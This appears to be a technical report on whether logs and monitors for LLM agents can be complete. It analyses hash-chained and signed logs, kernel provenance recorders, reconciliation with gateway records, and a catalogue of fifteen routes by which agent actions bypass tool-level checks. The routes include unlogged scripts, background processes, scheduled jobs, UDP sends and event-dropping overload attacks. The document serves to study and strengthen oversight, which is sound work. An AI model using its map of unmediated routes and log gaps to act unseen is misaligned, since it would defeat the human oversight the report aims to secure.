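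This technique is hard to apply to agents, because the harness usually has to return a result before the model takes its next step. Ligatti and colleagues think the strict reading is usually right for interactive programs like these. The stand-in results of Hempel and colleagues are a way around the problem. The monitor can hold a request that only reports success at the boundary while the agent continues as if it had succeeded, but it must decide at once on a request to fetch a web page, because the agent needs the page.

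The added power also does not help with actions that bypass the monitor. Ligatti and colleagues list this as a limit of their theory, since some properties may be unenforceable if a program has direct access to a device and the monitor cannot intercept that access. An edit automaton attached to `send_email` could hold the agent's message until the user approves it, but the script's copy would still reach the bookkeeper.

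### Whether a log needs mediation at all

None of the four premises requires a power to refuse, so a log can support claims about the past without complete mediation. If a recorder captured every email and every approval in March, accurately and in order, the firm can check rule (1) for March, even though the recorder could not have stopped anything.

*AgentSight* (2025) describes such a recorder for agents. It watches network traffic and events in the kernel, the core of the operating system, without requiring changes to the agent's software. *Secure and Trustworthy Provenance Collection for Digital Forensics* (Bates, Pohly and Butler, 2016) promotes a related idea, a "provenance monitor" meant to ensure the complete collection of data about where information came from and how it changed.

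Even if a recorder cannot refuse actions, every relevant effect must pass through a point it monitors, and the agent must be unable to switch it off or overload it. These requirements closely resemble Anderson's first two. A checkpoint that holds each email until it has written the log entry also prevents emails from going out unrecorded if the recorder fails.

Promises about future runs are more demanding, and the firm might make two different ones.

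A firm might promise that every unapproved email will show up in the log. A perfect record for March does not establish this for April, when the agent may run a script it has never run before. The firm needs a reason no email can leave unrecorded, such as a network that carries mail only through a logged channel. The network must block every other path, but it does not have to evaluate individual emails.

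The firm might instead promise that no unapproved email will leave at all. A complete log cannot guarantee this, because it records violations without preventing them. The firm needs a check point that refuses such emails, or another way to rule them out, such as giving the agent no connection to the outside. Schneider also mentions the option of proving, before a program runs, that it cannot violate the policy. In "proof-carrying code", the supplier delivers a program with a proof that a machine can check.

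Nobody can give such a proof for a language model's choices, but one can prove things about the software around the model that hold for a range of choices it might make. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) does this with machine-checked proofs. One theorem concerns an agent that follows a plan fixed in advance and may meet malicious instructions in what it reads. If, when the agent first reads untrusted material, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that such an instruction could call, then the instruction adds no leak that the plan itself would not allow. The theorem covers every model behaviour in which each injected instruction produces a single call, on a schedule fixed beforehand.

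The proofs rest on seven assumptions about the deployed system. One is complete mediation, which means that the monitor handles requests one at a time and the model has no other way to call a tool or read untrusted material. Dongol notes that the assumptions fail if the agent runs an unmediated browser. The proof in advance replaces trust in the model, but someone still has to build a barrier between the browser and the network.

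### Complete for which effects

"The log is complete" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the class *E*. For example, the office log records every call to `send_email` but not every email.

The choice of class involves a trade-off between completeness and scope. If the firm defines *E* as "emails sent by the `send_email` tool", the harness can easily record all of them, but rule (1) is about emails in general, so scope fails. If the firm defines *E* as "all disclosures to outsiders", almost any rule about confidentiality falls within scope, but the log must also cover uploads, web requests and messages in shared documents. Redefining the class only changes which premise is hard to satisfy. Hempel and colleagues make a related criticism of defences built into an agent's tool framework. These defences mediate only the tools the developer declared, so complete mediation becomes an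 assumption about the deployment.

A log that is complete for one class of events is also complete for any smaller class within it, provided the entries are detailed enough to identify that class's members. Combining classes is harder. Suppose a mail relay keeps a complete log of emails and a separate server keeps a complete log of approvals. Together the logs cover both kinds of event, but rule (1) also depends on their order. If the two clocks differ by five seconds and an approval and an email are two seconds apart, the merged log cannot establish which came first.

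Even a monitor that encloses the whole agent mediates only a limited class of actions. KAIROS mediates changes to the user's working directory, network requests and exchanges with the user. It leaves out temporary files inside the virtual machine, which nobody outside can see. It also treats the connection to the language model's provider as internal, so the monitor logs that traffic but always lets it pass. A firm that counts sending a customer's data to the provider as a disclosure would have to add that connection to the class and have the monitor check it.

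A precise class is often narrower than the claim that prompted it. Zhao and colleagues take a firm's statement that "a person approves every external email" and rewrite it so that it can be checked. The new version covers only emails with an attachment that the agent sent to external addresses between 1 and 31 March, under version 3 of a named policy. One approval counts for a batch of documents to the same recipient. Emails without an attachment are outside the class, so a perfect score on the rewritten claim is no evidence about whether a person approved them.

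## Why a signed log can still be incomplete

People often respond to doubts about an agent's log by making the log tamper-evident, so that a reader can detect later changes. A draft Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard on agent identity, which Zhao and colleagues discuss, requires audit records to be tamper-evident. The techniques work well against later edits, but the office agent's log was already incomplete when the harness wrote it.

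### Chains, signatures and deposited hashes

A hash function H turns a text of any length into a short string, its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, the harness stores with each entry c<sub>i</sub> the value

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ c<sub>i</sub>),

where ‖ joins two texts and the chain begins from a fixed value. Each hash depends on its own entry and on every earlier one.

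Suppose an employee wants to blame the agent for the quote and changes the user's answer at position 2 from "yes" to "no". A reader who recomputes h<sub>2</sub> gets a different value from the stored one. But the hash function is public, so the employee can also replace h<sub>2</sub> and h<sub>3</sub> with recomputed values, and the altered log then passes if the chain is its only protection.

The harness signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Signatures stop this employee, who cannot sign the new hashes without the private key. But the firm has the key, so it can rewrite the log and sign it again. It can also cut off the last entries, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

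To guard against tampering by the firm, the harness can send its latest hash to an outside party, which keeps it with the date. Zhao and colleagues call this copy a checkpoint, but this report uses "deposited hash" to avoid confusion with a check point. Once an outsider holds h<sub>3</sub>, nobody can change or remove any of the four entries without causing a mismatch. The firm can still rewrite entries made after the last deposit.

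| Alteration | Chain only | Chain and signatures | Chain, signatures and deposited hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an entry and leaves the hashes alone | exposed | exposed | exposed |
| Someone without the key edits an entry and recomputes the hashes | hidden | exposed | exposed |
| The firm edits an entry, recomputes and signs again | hidden | hidden | exposed, if the entry predates the deposit |
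| The firm cuts off the last entries | hidden | hidden | exposed, if the deposit covers them |
| The harness never writes an entry for an action | hidden | hidden | hidden |

Nian and colleagues report that checking calls before execution and keeping tamper-evident records of them added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. They grade a log's integrity on a four-step scale: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. They measure coverage separately, as the fraction of relevant actions that appear in the log, so a signed log can still omit many of them.

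### Actions without an entry

The last row of the table follows from how a chain works. The harness computes h<sub>3</sub> from only the four entries. Those entries are the same whether the office script only checks the totals or also emails the bookkeeper, so the hashes, the signatures and the deposited hash are the same too.

In Corollary 3, Zhao and colleagues state the general result that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the audited party's own entries cannot justify the verdict "supported" when a further violation could always escape the independent records. The same condition is the premise of their first corollary. Omitting an action from the log changes neither the signed entries nor the checkpoint, so both still verify and Lemma 1 applies as before.

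If the entries are numbered, a reader can notice that entry 2 was removed because the numbers jump from 1 to 3. But the harness assigns a number only when it writes an entry, so an email that was never logged leaves no gap.

### Twenty-eight false records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a widely used coding harness, then modified the single function that appends the model's replies to that record. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a closing paragraph that the model had not written, stating that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

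The researchers found all 14 omitted replies and all 14 invented paragraphs by comparing the harness's record with a second record, which they call a ledger. A separate program outside the harness wrote the ledger. It logged every request and reply at a proxy between the harness and the model, and it also logged the processes that started and the files that changed on the machine itself. The omitted replies appeared only in the ledger, and the invented paragraphs appeared only in the harness's record. The researchers repeated the runs with the harness confined so that it could reach the outside only through the proxy, and got the same counts.

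Reading the records carefully was a poor way to detect omissions. The researchers asked two language models whether each record was a faithful account. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 records with an omitted reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude did better on the records with an invented paragraph, rejecting all 14. DeepSeek rejected 11 of them, the same number as for honest records.

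The experiment is strong evidence about seals, but its two comparisons cover less than the ledger does. They check the model's texts, the arguments of its tool calls and the tool outputs sent back to it, but not the ledger's entries for processes and files, because the harness's record has no corresponding entries. With the office agent, the ledger would show that the script started, and probably that the draft disappeared, but neither comparison would flag these events. An email sent from inside the script's own process might not appear in the ledger. The 28 detections therefore concern the conversation between harness and model, which is only part of what a log must cover to be complete for a rule about effects.

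Where the second record was made also mattered in a harder experiment. Dai and colleagues made a harness replace the output of a failing test with a passing one before either the model or the record received it. The proxy logged the false output too, since the harness had sent it to the model. The ledger exposed the replacement in all 11 runs where it occurred, but only because it also held the test process's exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system to report success or failure.

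An unmodified harness can leave gaps too. SWE-agent, a research harness for coding, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and saves no record of the reply or the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, 35 because the harness had rejected them. A rejected call has no effect, so omitting it would not hide a deleted file, but the records could not show that the model never asked to delete one.

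The same researchers looked for a better practice in the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, and one of those added a checksum that it computed itself.

### Provenance monitors

Operating-system researchers worked on complete records of provenance, the history of data, before language-model agents existed. *Hi-Fi* (Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2012) applied Anderson's three requirements to the software that collects this history. If the collector always runs, every event appears in the record. If nobody can tamper with the collector, the record contains no false entries. If the collector is small enough to verify, we can be certain of both.

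Earlier collectors intercepted system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. They missed what the kernel does on its own, because it does not make system calls to itself. Pohly and colleagues give the example of the kernel starting the interpreter for a script, which is close to what happens when the office agent runs its old script. Hi-Fi instead uses Linux Security Modules, a set of points in the kernel where added code runs just before an access to a file, a socket or another kernel object. The researchers released simulated malware on three connected virtual machines, and the record showed each behaviour they tested. Hi-Fi slowed a representative workload by less than 3%.

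Hi-Fi cannot record each read and write to a memory-mapped file. Once a program has mapped a file into its memory, it can read and write the file there without involving the kernel again. Hi-Fi therefore records the mapping and assumes that data flowed wherever it could have. The record then misses no flow, but it may include some that never happened.

*Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel* (Bates, Tian and colleagues, 2015) presents Linux Provenance Modules, a general framework built on the same principle. The framework places more than 170 recording points in the kernel, each directly after an existing access check. It denies an operation if it cannot produce a record of it. Because it records operations only after the kernel has authorised them, attempts that the kernel refuses do not appear in the record.

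This means the recorder can refuse an access, but only when it cannot record it. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) notes that earlier provenance monitors generally worked this way, denying an access if, for instance, memory had run out. The paper's own system, CamQuery, also lets security software refuse an access because of the history of the data or program involved.

In Linux Provenance Modules, each recording point follows one of the kernel's existing access checks. Other researchers had verified that these checks cover every sensitive operation on the kernel's main types of object. Bates and colleagues relied on that result to argue that the log is complete, and did not separately verify their own code. They also assumed that the kernel can be trusted, since any code loaded into it can alter the recorder's memory. Under those assumptions, their argument is a much better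 reason than a signature to believe a log is complete, because it concerns the paths by which an event could occur.

### Events lost under load

A recorder with perfectly placed recording points can still lose events before they reach the disk. The kernel usually puts events in a fixed-size buffer, which another program empties. If events arrive faster than that program can save them, the buffer fills and the system drops some.

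An attacker can deliberately cause a log to lose events. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, studied such attacks under the name "super producer threat". Mao, Ujcich and Ma (2025), in *No Provenance Left Behind*, demonstrated one against Sysdig, a popular recording tool for Linux. While five threads scanned a system directory to generate events, the attacker compressed a folder of secret files, uploaded the archive to a remote server, downloaded a malicious script and overwrote a harmless one with it. Sysdig was losing nearly 100% of events, and an investigator reconstructing the attack from its record would have found none of these steps.

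The scan needed no special privileges. A coding agent that searches a large directory or compiles a big program might create a similar load without hostile intent. A dropped event never reaches the log file or enters the hash chain, so the signed log still verifies.

*Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) examined systems designed to protect logs from an attacker who has taken over the machine. It found that inefficient processing kept these systems from producing entries for the vast majority of attack events. A more efficient recorder, *eAudit*, sustains workloads ten times as intense as those that cause major losses in existing systems, according to its designers. But Mao and colleagues point out that its buffers can still overflow if the recorder gets too little processor time. They changed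 the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next, and trained it to give the recorder enough time. Their scheduler lost no events in tests where others lost 39% to 98%, but they state that this empirical result does not formally guarantee completeness.

The alternative is to stop the machine. *auditctl(8)*, the manual page for the control program of Linux's audit system, describes three settings for critical errors such as an overfull queue. The kernel can do nothing, print a message or panic, which halts it. Printing a message is the default, but the manual page suggests that secure environments will probably want the panic setting. Grubb explains in *audit_set_failure(3)* that this setting prevents use of the machine once it has lost audit events. Linux Provenance Modules behaves similarly. If an attacker exhausts the resources needed for recording, the kernel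 refuses all operations and the machine stops working.

A firm that runs agents on shared servers may not want a server to shut down whenever audit events are lost, because any program that generates enough events could then shut it down. If the firm keeps the default, which reports the loss and lets the server keep running, it should assume that the missing events could be anything. Even if the loss lasted only a second, the firm can't tell from the audit log whether a claim that no file was deleted that day is true.

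### Comparing the log with an independent record

Financial auditors test for invented and missing entries in opposite directions. To test occurrence, an auditor picks entries from the books and looks for outside evidence that each event happened. To test completeness, the auditor starts with evidence from outside the books, such as confirmations from other companies, and looks for the matching entries. The auditor can't find an unrecorded bill by selecting entries from the books.

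The office firm can do the same with a mail gateway run by another team. Let G be the set of emails in the gateway's record and L the set in the agent's log. The comparison, which auditors call reconciliation, yields two lists:

- G \ L, the emails that passed the gateway but have no log entry. These are failures of completeness.
- L \ G, the emails in the log that never passed the gateway. These are failures of occurrence, such as a mail tool that returns "sent" without sending anything.

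For the office agent, G contains the quote to the customer and the copy to the bookkeeper, while L contains only the quote to the customer. The copy is therefore in G \ L, and the firm learns of an email it could not have found by inspecting the signed log.

This check depends on matching the two records correctly. A shared identifier for each email makes that easy; otherwise the firm has to compare recipients, times and attachments. Zhao and colleagues observe that the seven minimum audit fields in the IETF draft include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient. The gateway must also record which program sent each message, because if the sales clerk and the agent use the same account, an unmatched email might be the clerk's.

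Two unaltered records can also differ for harmless reasons, so a practical comparison needs exceptions. In one test by Dai and colleagues, the comparison for invented or changed items flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when it used only the exceptions named in advance, mostly because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model. With exceptions added after the researchers had read the records, it flagged one. They then froze all the rules before collecting 84 further runs. That comparison raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, and the two comparisons together caught 64 of 66 planted alterations. One of the two misses changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a final tool output, where the exception applied, so an attacker who knew the exceptions could use them to hide false entries.

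If both lists are empty, we can draw conclusions only about effects that have to pass through the gateway. If the script uploads the quote to a file-sharing site without going through the gateway, the records will still agree.

The gateway's record also needs an owner whom the firm's agent team cannot overrule. Dai and colleagues found a partial solution for model traffic. The model's provider keeps its own copies of calls, which an operator who rewrote the ledger could not change. For the 84 runs, all 708 copies matched the ledger byte for byte. But they cover only traffic between the harness and the model, so the provider has no copy of an email the script sends.

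### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Zhao and colleagues note that, after an amendment in July 2026, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to, so many office agents may fall outside the rule.

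Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, or who should write them. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a contributor's opinion post on the European Commission's Futurium platform and not official guidance, argues that most agent logging shows only that the operator kept a log. An outsider needs a record they can believe without trusting the operator. The practical difficulty for a firm that wants to provide one is finding a point that every relevant effect must pass through, which requires a list of the ways an agent's decision can reach the outside world.

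## The routes from a model's decision to an effect

To claim that every email or deletion passes a checkpoint, a firm has to know every way its agent can send email or delete files. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 general routes by which a language-model agent's decision can lead to an effect. They then worked out which routes a control could check from different positions in the system, and tested part of the result on running software.

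### Fifteen routes in nine families

Many of the routes involve a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to the harness, usually through MCP. The names below are simplified.

| Family | Route | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | In-memory tool | A tool computes something and changes nothing outside the harness |
| | Direct operation | The harness's own code works on a file or a network socket |
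| Started programs | Child process | The harness starts a program, such as a shell, and waits for it to finish |
| | Background process | A started program keeps running after the tool call returns |
| Network | Direct connection | The harness or a child process connects to something other than a tool server |
| | Local go-between | Code contacts a helper on the same machine, which acts or passes the request on |
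| Remote tool servers | HTTP tool call | The harness calls a tool server over the web's standard protocol |
| Local tool servers | Pipe call | The harness calls a tool server that it runs as a child process |
| | Local-socket call | The harness calls a tool server through another local channel |
| Nested calls | Wrapped call | The code of one tool calls a tool server itself |
| Delegation | Sub-agent | The harness hands work to another agent |
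| Deferred work | Scheduled job | The harness leaves a task with a scheduler or a similar service |
| Outside tool calls | Acted-on text | The harness turns the model's ordinary reply into file changes or commands |
| | Other protocol request | The harness asks a tool server for something other than a tool call, such as a stored document |
| | Server's request | A tool server sends a request back to the harness |

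A child process and a background process both begin when the harness starts a program. The child process ends before the tool call returns, so Toyoda and colleagues treat its actions as covered by the check on that call. A background process keeps running after the call returns. Suppose the office script checked the totals, reported "totals correct" and left a program running that emails a sales summary at midnight. The harness checked the script in the afternoon, but the program sends the email without a new call for the harness to check.

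A scheduled job also acts later, but the scheduler starts it, so its process is not a descendant of the harness. A monitor that follows the harness's processes and their descendants can connect the midnight email to the agent if a background process sent it. If a scheduled job sent it, the monitor needs other evidence of who scheduled the job.

Of these routes, a log of tool calls is least able to capture acted-on text, which is ordinary model output that other software acts on. For example, Aider, the coding harness from the hash-chain experiment, reads file edits out of the model's ordinary replies and applies them. The model makes no tool call, so even a complete and accurate log of tool calls has no entry for those edits.

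The boundary around direct operations is more debatable. Toyoda and colleagues give the file tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, as an example. They say that a control in the harness has no dispatch to inspect on this route, meaning no step at which the harness hands a request to a tool. But the model requests those file tools through ordinary tool calls, and a harness can check a call before running the tool's code. That check cannot cover the file operation the code then carries out, which may differ from the one requested.

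An effect can also use more than one route. The office script's email came from a child process that opened a direct connection.

### Coverage by placement

Toyoda and colleagues consider eight placements for a control, including having none. One is a gateway, which is a relay between the harness and its tool servers. Others are a permission chain, the rules by which the harness itself decides whether to run a requested tool, and a policy engine, a separate rule checker built into the harness. The last placement is the kernel.

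They determined the outcome for each pair of route and placement by reasoning. A route is "checked" if it crosses the point where the control applies its policy. It is "prevented" if something outside the policy blocks it, such as a filter that stops all other network traffic. It is "bypassed" if it is neither checked nor prevented. Some outcomes are conditional because they depend on how a firm connects the parts. The table shows the number of routes with each outcome.

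| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Conditional | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool calls | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with other network traffic blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with other network traffic blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness permission chain | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Permission chain and HTTP gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
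| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The permission chain checks in-memory tools, child processes and the three ordinary kinds of tool-server call. Whether it checks a sub-agent depends on whether the sub-agent shares the parent's permission chain or brings its own. A control at the kernel doesn't cover in-memory tools, because they make no system calls, and it covers scheduled jobs only if the eventual work reaches a point that the control monitors. It covers all the other routes.

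Five routes cross no check point above the kernel: direct operations, background processes, local go-betweens, scheduled jobs and requests from a tool server. Adding more controls at the gateway or in the harness does not help with these. Toyoda and colleagues' results suggest that combining such controls can still extend coverage to other routes. The permission chain does not prevent direct connections, but a gateway with other traffic blocked does, so a firm that used both would cover a route that the permission chain alone misses. Their conclusion that combining controls gives a check more information but no extra coverage therefore seems too pessimistic.

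The counts give every route the same weight, so they are a poor guide to any particular rule. An in-memory tool has no effect in the sense used here, because it changes only the agent's temporary state. If it is excluded, the permission chain checks four of 14 routes, and the kernel's only certain gap disappears. A firm concerned with email can also ignore routes its agent cannot use. An HTTP gateway might cover the only remaining route if the agent has no shell and no other network access.

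Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified operate at points where coverage is narrow. Gateways are the largest group, and very few products operate in the kernel.

### Fifteen replayed actions

For the test, a program replayed a fixed series of 15 actions through a real harness, without a language model, so every run attempted the same actions. Seven were tool calls, over HTTP or a pipe. The other eight were file writes, program starts, direct network traffic and access to stored credentials. The 15 actions used only four of the 15 routes (direct operations, direct connections, HTTP tool calls and pipe calls), so the outcomes for the other 11 routes are based only on reasoning.

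A separate sensor called Tracee recorded kernel events during each run. The researchers treated its record as the ground truth and compared the control's decisions with it. They accepted a reported denial only if the kernel events that the action would have caused were absent. Before each run they also attempted one action that the policy had to refuse, because a control that was still starting up would have appeared to have gaps.

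They ran one harness, Pi, under all eight placements. They ran a second, OpenClaw, only with the HTTP gateway, and its counts matched Pi's there. The controls above the kernel behaved as predicted. The HTTP gateway recorded decisions only for HTTP tool calls. With a permission chain and a gateway together, the system checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked.

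The kernel result fit the prediction less well. The control tested in that position was ActPlane, which *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a way to enforce an agent's rules in the operating system. It checked seven actions, allowing six and denying one. It missed the other eight, which were all seven tool calls and one UDP send, a network message that needs no prior connection. The kernel position covers 13 of 15 routes in theory, but ActPlane scored the same as the permission chain with a gateway. The two controls checked entirely different actions, so together they would have covered everything except the UDP send.

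The difference comes from hooks, the places in the kernel where a control attaches its code. Toyoda and colleagues explain that a control in the kernel checks a channel only if one of its hooks covers that channel. Zheng and colleagues list hooks for starting and ending programs, for opening, reading, writing and deleting files, and for network connections. They claim that ActPlane checks every event that reaches a configured hook, but this claim doesn't cover events that reach none. ActPlane also depends on the host's kernel version. It would not load on two of the versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried, so they ran that test only on a third.

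Older security products also don't always use every check available to them where they run. *Analyzing the Overhead of Filesystem Protection Using Linux Security Modules* (2021) compared products that plug into the kernel's standard access-check points. Two of them, Smack and TOMOYO, had no code at the kernel's check point for reading from and writing to files that are already open. A buyer who reads only that a control "runs in the kernel" cannot tell whether it covers file writes or tool calls.

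### What "checked" means

Toyoda and colleagues specify that "checked" means only that an action's channel crosses a point where the control applies its policy. The policy may be badly written, and the control may make the wrong decision. For programs started by a shell tool, "checked" can mean even less.

In the office example, the `run_shell` call crosses the harness's permission chain, which can examine the command line and refuse it. The command line names a script that deletes the draft quote, sends an email, and ends before the call returns. By the definitions above, the deletion took the child-process route, which the permission chain "checks", although no software examined the deletion. The email counts as a direct connection, which the permission chain does not check. The two actions are therefore marked differently, even though the harness had the same information about both.

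Complete mediation, as defined earlier, requires the effect itself to pass through a checkpoint, so the permission chain mediates the start of the script but not either of its effects. The check still has some value, because refusing the call would have prevented both effects. But to refuse it for the right reason, the harness would have had to read the script and determine what it does.

Whether the permission chain checks the start of a program depends on whether a tool call led to it. In the replayed runs, program starts bypassed every control inside the harness, although the reasoned outcomes mark child processes as checked there. The two results are compatible because the test did not use the child-process route, so its program starts must have counted as direct operations by the harness's own code.

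Zheng and colleagues measured how much tool-level checks miss when the effect happens below the tool call. They took 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects and had a coding agent break each rule three times, once with a plain tool call, once inside a script, and once behind a command that looked harmless. They compared ActPlane with three controls that examine tool calls: a language model that judges each call, a set of text patterns, and a system that tracks where data came from. All four did about equally well on the plain violations. On the hidden ones, the three tool-level controls scored nearly zero because the prohibited effect was not in the tool calls they examined.

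A check in the kernel can act before or after an operation. According to Zheng and colleagues, ActPlane uses one mechanism to refuse an operation before it happens and another, called tracepoints, to observe operations and kill a process afterwards. Toyoda and colleagues tested it in tracepoint mode. Killing a program as it starts may well prevent whatever it was going to do, but if the process has already sent a message, killing it does not bring the message back. For such effects, tracepoint mode is closer to recording than to mediation.

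Remote effects are also difficult to control from the local kernel. When the office agent sends an email by calling a mail service on another company's servers, the local kernel handles the connection to that service, and Toyoda and colleagues mark HTTP tool calls as checked from the kernel. But the mail company's machine sends the email, and the local kernel's events contain neither the recipient nor the text. A kernel control could block the mail service entirely, but it could not by itself allow approved emails and refuse the rest.

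### Whether a list can be exhaustive

Toyoda and colleagues based the 15 routes on how actions reach their effects in real harnesses. The researchers and two language models each proposed a list, reviewed the others' proposals and agreed on a final version. Their agreement is some evidence that nothing obvious is missing, though people and models that know the same harnesses may also overlook the same things.

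At least one common arrangement fits none of the 15 descriptions well. Anthropic's *MCP connector* describes a feature that lets a developer name remote tool servers in the request to the model. The model provider's service then connects to those servers, so the developer doesn't need an MCP client. The developer's gateway, harness and kernel handle only the conversation with the model, so none of them can check a tool call before it runs.

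Lists also differ because people divide the routes differently. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for controlling agents while they run, requires an enforced deployment to cover retries, alternate credentials, direct calls to a service's programming library, shell subprocesses and background workers. Two of these can each occur on several of the 15 routes listed. For example, an agent might send one email under its own account and another under the sales clerk's. Both may take the same route through the machine, but a gate that recognises the agent by its account would check only the first.

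If a firm asked experts to look for a sixteenth route and they found none, that would prove no more than the failed break-in attempts that Anderson discounted. He traced the difficulty to designers adding protections one at a time, without a model of the whole system. Without that model, nobody can determine where checks are required, and therefore whether one is missing. He wanted a proof that the mechanism is always invoked and cannot be circumvented.

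Researchers have come closest to such a proof where all the possible paths are written down, as they are in a program's source code. One example is the access checks of Linux Security Modules, which developers placed by hand throughout a large body of code. Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang point out in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (2002) that checks deep inside the kernel are faster and more secure than checks at the system-call boundary, but that it is harder to verify whether they cover everything. The researchers' first tools monitored the kernel while it ran test programs, so they could reveal errors only on the paths those programs used.

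In a second study, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, analysed the source code without running it. The method treats permission as part of a variable's type:

1. Every variable that refers to a protected object, such as a file, starts with the label "unchecked".
2. After an access check, the code continues with a new variable labelled "checked".
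3. Every function that operates on a protected object accepts only "checked" variables.
4. A tool called CQUAL follows the variables from function to function and reports an error wherever an "unchecked" one reaches a function that requires "checked".

If the tool reports no errors and its assumptions hold, no path in the code reaches a protected operation without a check. On four parts of Linux 2.4.9 it reported 524 errors. Most were false alarms, and marking a small number of harmless functions by hand removed about three quarters of them. At least one error was real and exploitable. The kernel checked a file and then looked it up a second time before locking it, so it could lock a file it had never checked. Zhang and colleagues note that tests with well-behaved programs would probably not have revealed this error. The kernel's developers fixed it.

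This is a much better argument than a failed search, but it still depends on a list, because the analysis covers only operations on 12 chosen types of data, including files, sockets and shared memory. Zhang and colleagues did not consider bugs that could let a program reach the kernel's objects in some other way, which they call a separate problem. They also skipped global variables, which make up under 2% of the protected objects, and they describe a kind of assignment for which their tool misses errors.

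No comparable analysis of the agent's side is possible when the agent has a shell, because it can write and run programs that did not exist when the analysis was made. An analyst can still examine the kernel, whose code is fixed until the next version. In 2019, Linux gained io_uring, an interface through which a program can queue operations for the kernel instead of making a separate system call for each one. More than two years later, Moore (2021) included security-module controls and auditing for io_uring among the changes for version 5.16. Anyone who had verified the checks in an older kernel would have had to repeat the work after these changes.

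### Ways to establish coverage

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) presents SoundGate, a gate that runs outside the agent's software. Each tool submits an effect to the gate before carrying it out. Khan proved properties of a model of the gate's logic, for instance that it never releases an effect after a person has rejected it. The proofs do not cover effects that no tool submits. Khan calls complete mediation "the reference-monitor obligation, not a theorem". The paper treats ensuring that every effect goes through the gate as the deployment's responsibility, and ranks the ways of doing so.

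The weakest way to meet the obligation is to rely on developers to wrap each tool in code that checks with the gate first. Any tool they forget to wrap can run without that check. A program that searches the source code for unwrapped calls will find some of these omissions, but it will miss calls that the software selects at run time and calls inside third-party libraries.

The operating system can enforce mediation better. Khan put tools in an environment whose only network destination was the gate, so the kernel refused every other connection. A second version used kernel hooks to refuse traffic to any other address, including messages sent without a connection, which ActPlane missed. Neither version affects shared files, shared memory or messages between local programs, so Khan added a filter that refuses the relevant system calls by default. A test tool that tried all three channels without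 requesting permission from the gate succeeded on each one without the filter and on none with it.

If wrappers are the only check, a tool that the developer forgot to wrap still works, and nobody notices that its effects go unchecked. If the network is closed by default, the same tool fails the first time it tries to connect, and the developer sees an error message. Even if a list of allowed connections has the same items as a list of routes to check, an omission from it breaks a tool instead of leaving a route unchecked.

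Hempel and colleagues rely on this for their monitor at the edge of a virtual machine. If the machine has no other channel to the outside, it doesn't matter whether the agent used a tool call, a script or a program it had just written, and nobody has to list those routes. The designers still have to show that the virtual machine has only the openings they believe it has. The list of openings is shorter than the list of routes and doesn't grow when the agent learns to use a new program, but the guarantee still depends on the correctness of the software that enforces the boundary. It also doesn't cover what a remote service does with a request after the monitor lets it through.

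A single overlooked route around the check is enough to break the guarantee, and the records may not show it. *CONTINUITY* (2026), which proposes signed permits for agents' actions, includes a test in which the researchers deliberately left a direct path around the check. The prohibited effect happened, but every permit and receipt on the normal path was still correct.

Running a control in observation mode before letting it refuse anything can help find such paths. *ZeroGate* recommends this for discovering tools that nobody has connected to the control, but warns that observation cannot show that the control would have prevented an effect. It also says that claims about coverage must exclude any route the control does not cover. *Metis* (2026) says that a gate should report which paths it actually mediates, because equivalent effects can pass through tools with different checks. For the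 office firm, such a report might state that all network traffic from the agent's virtual machine passes through a relay, but that the relay does not cover emails sent by remote tool servers that the model's provider contacts directly.

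## Architectures that check at the tool interface

Many controls for agents check each tool call before the tool runs, either in the harness or in a gateway. Checking here is convenient because the request is easy to read. A call to `send_email` contains the recipient and text, whereas the same email on the network is a stream of encrypted bytes. But a check on tool calls covers an effect only if the effect cannot happen without a call that describes it. How far this holds depends on what the tools do and what else the agent can reach.

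### A fixed catalogue

In the simplest design, the agent can act only by calling tools from a fixed catalogue, each with a set name and typed arguments. It has no shell, so every request goes through the harness. The office firm might replace `run_shell` with a tool called `check_totals`. Dongol cites AgentDojo's harness as achieving complete mediation, because the harness itself checks and executes every call and every fetch of outside material.

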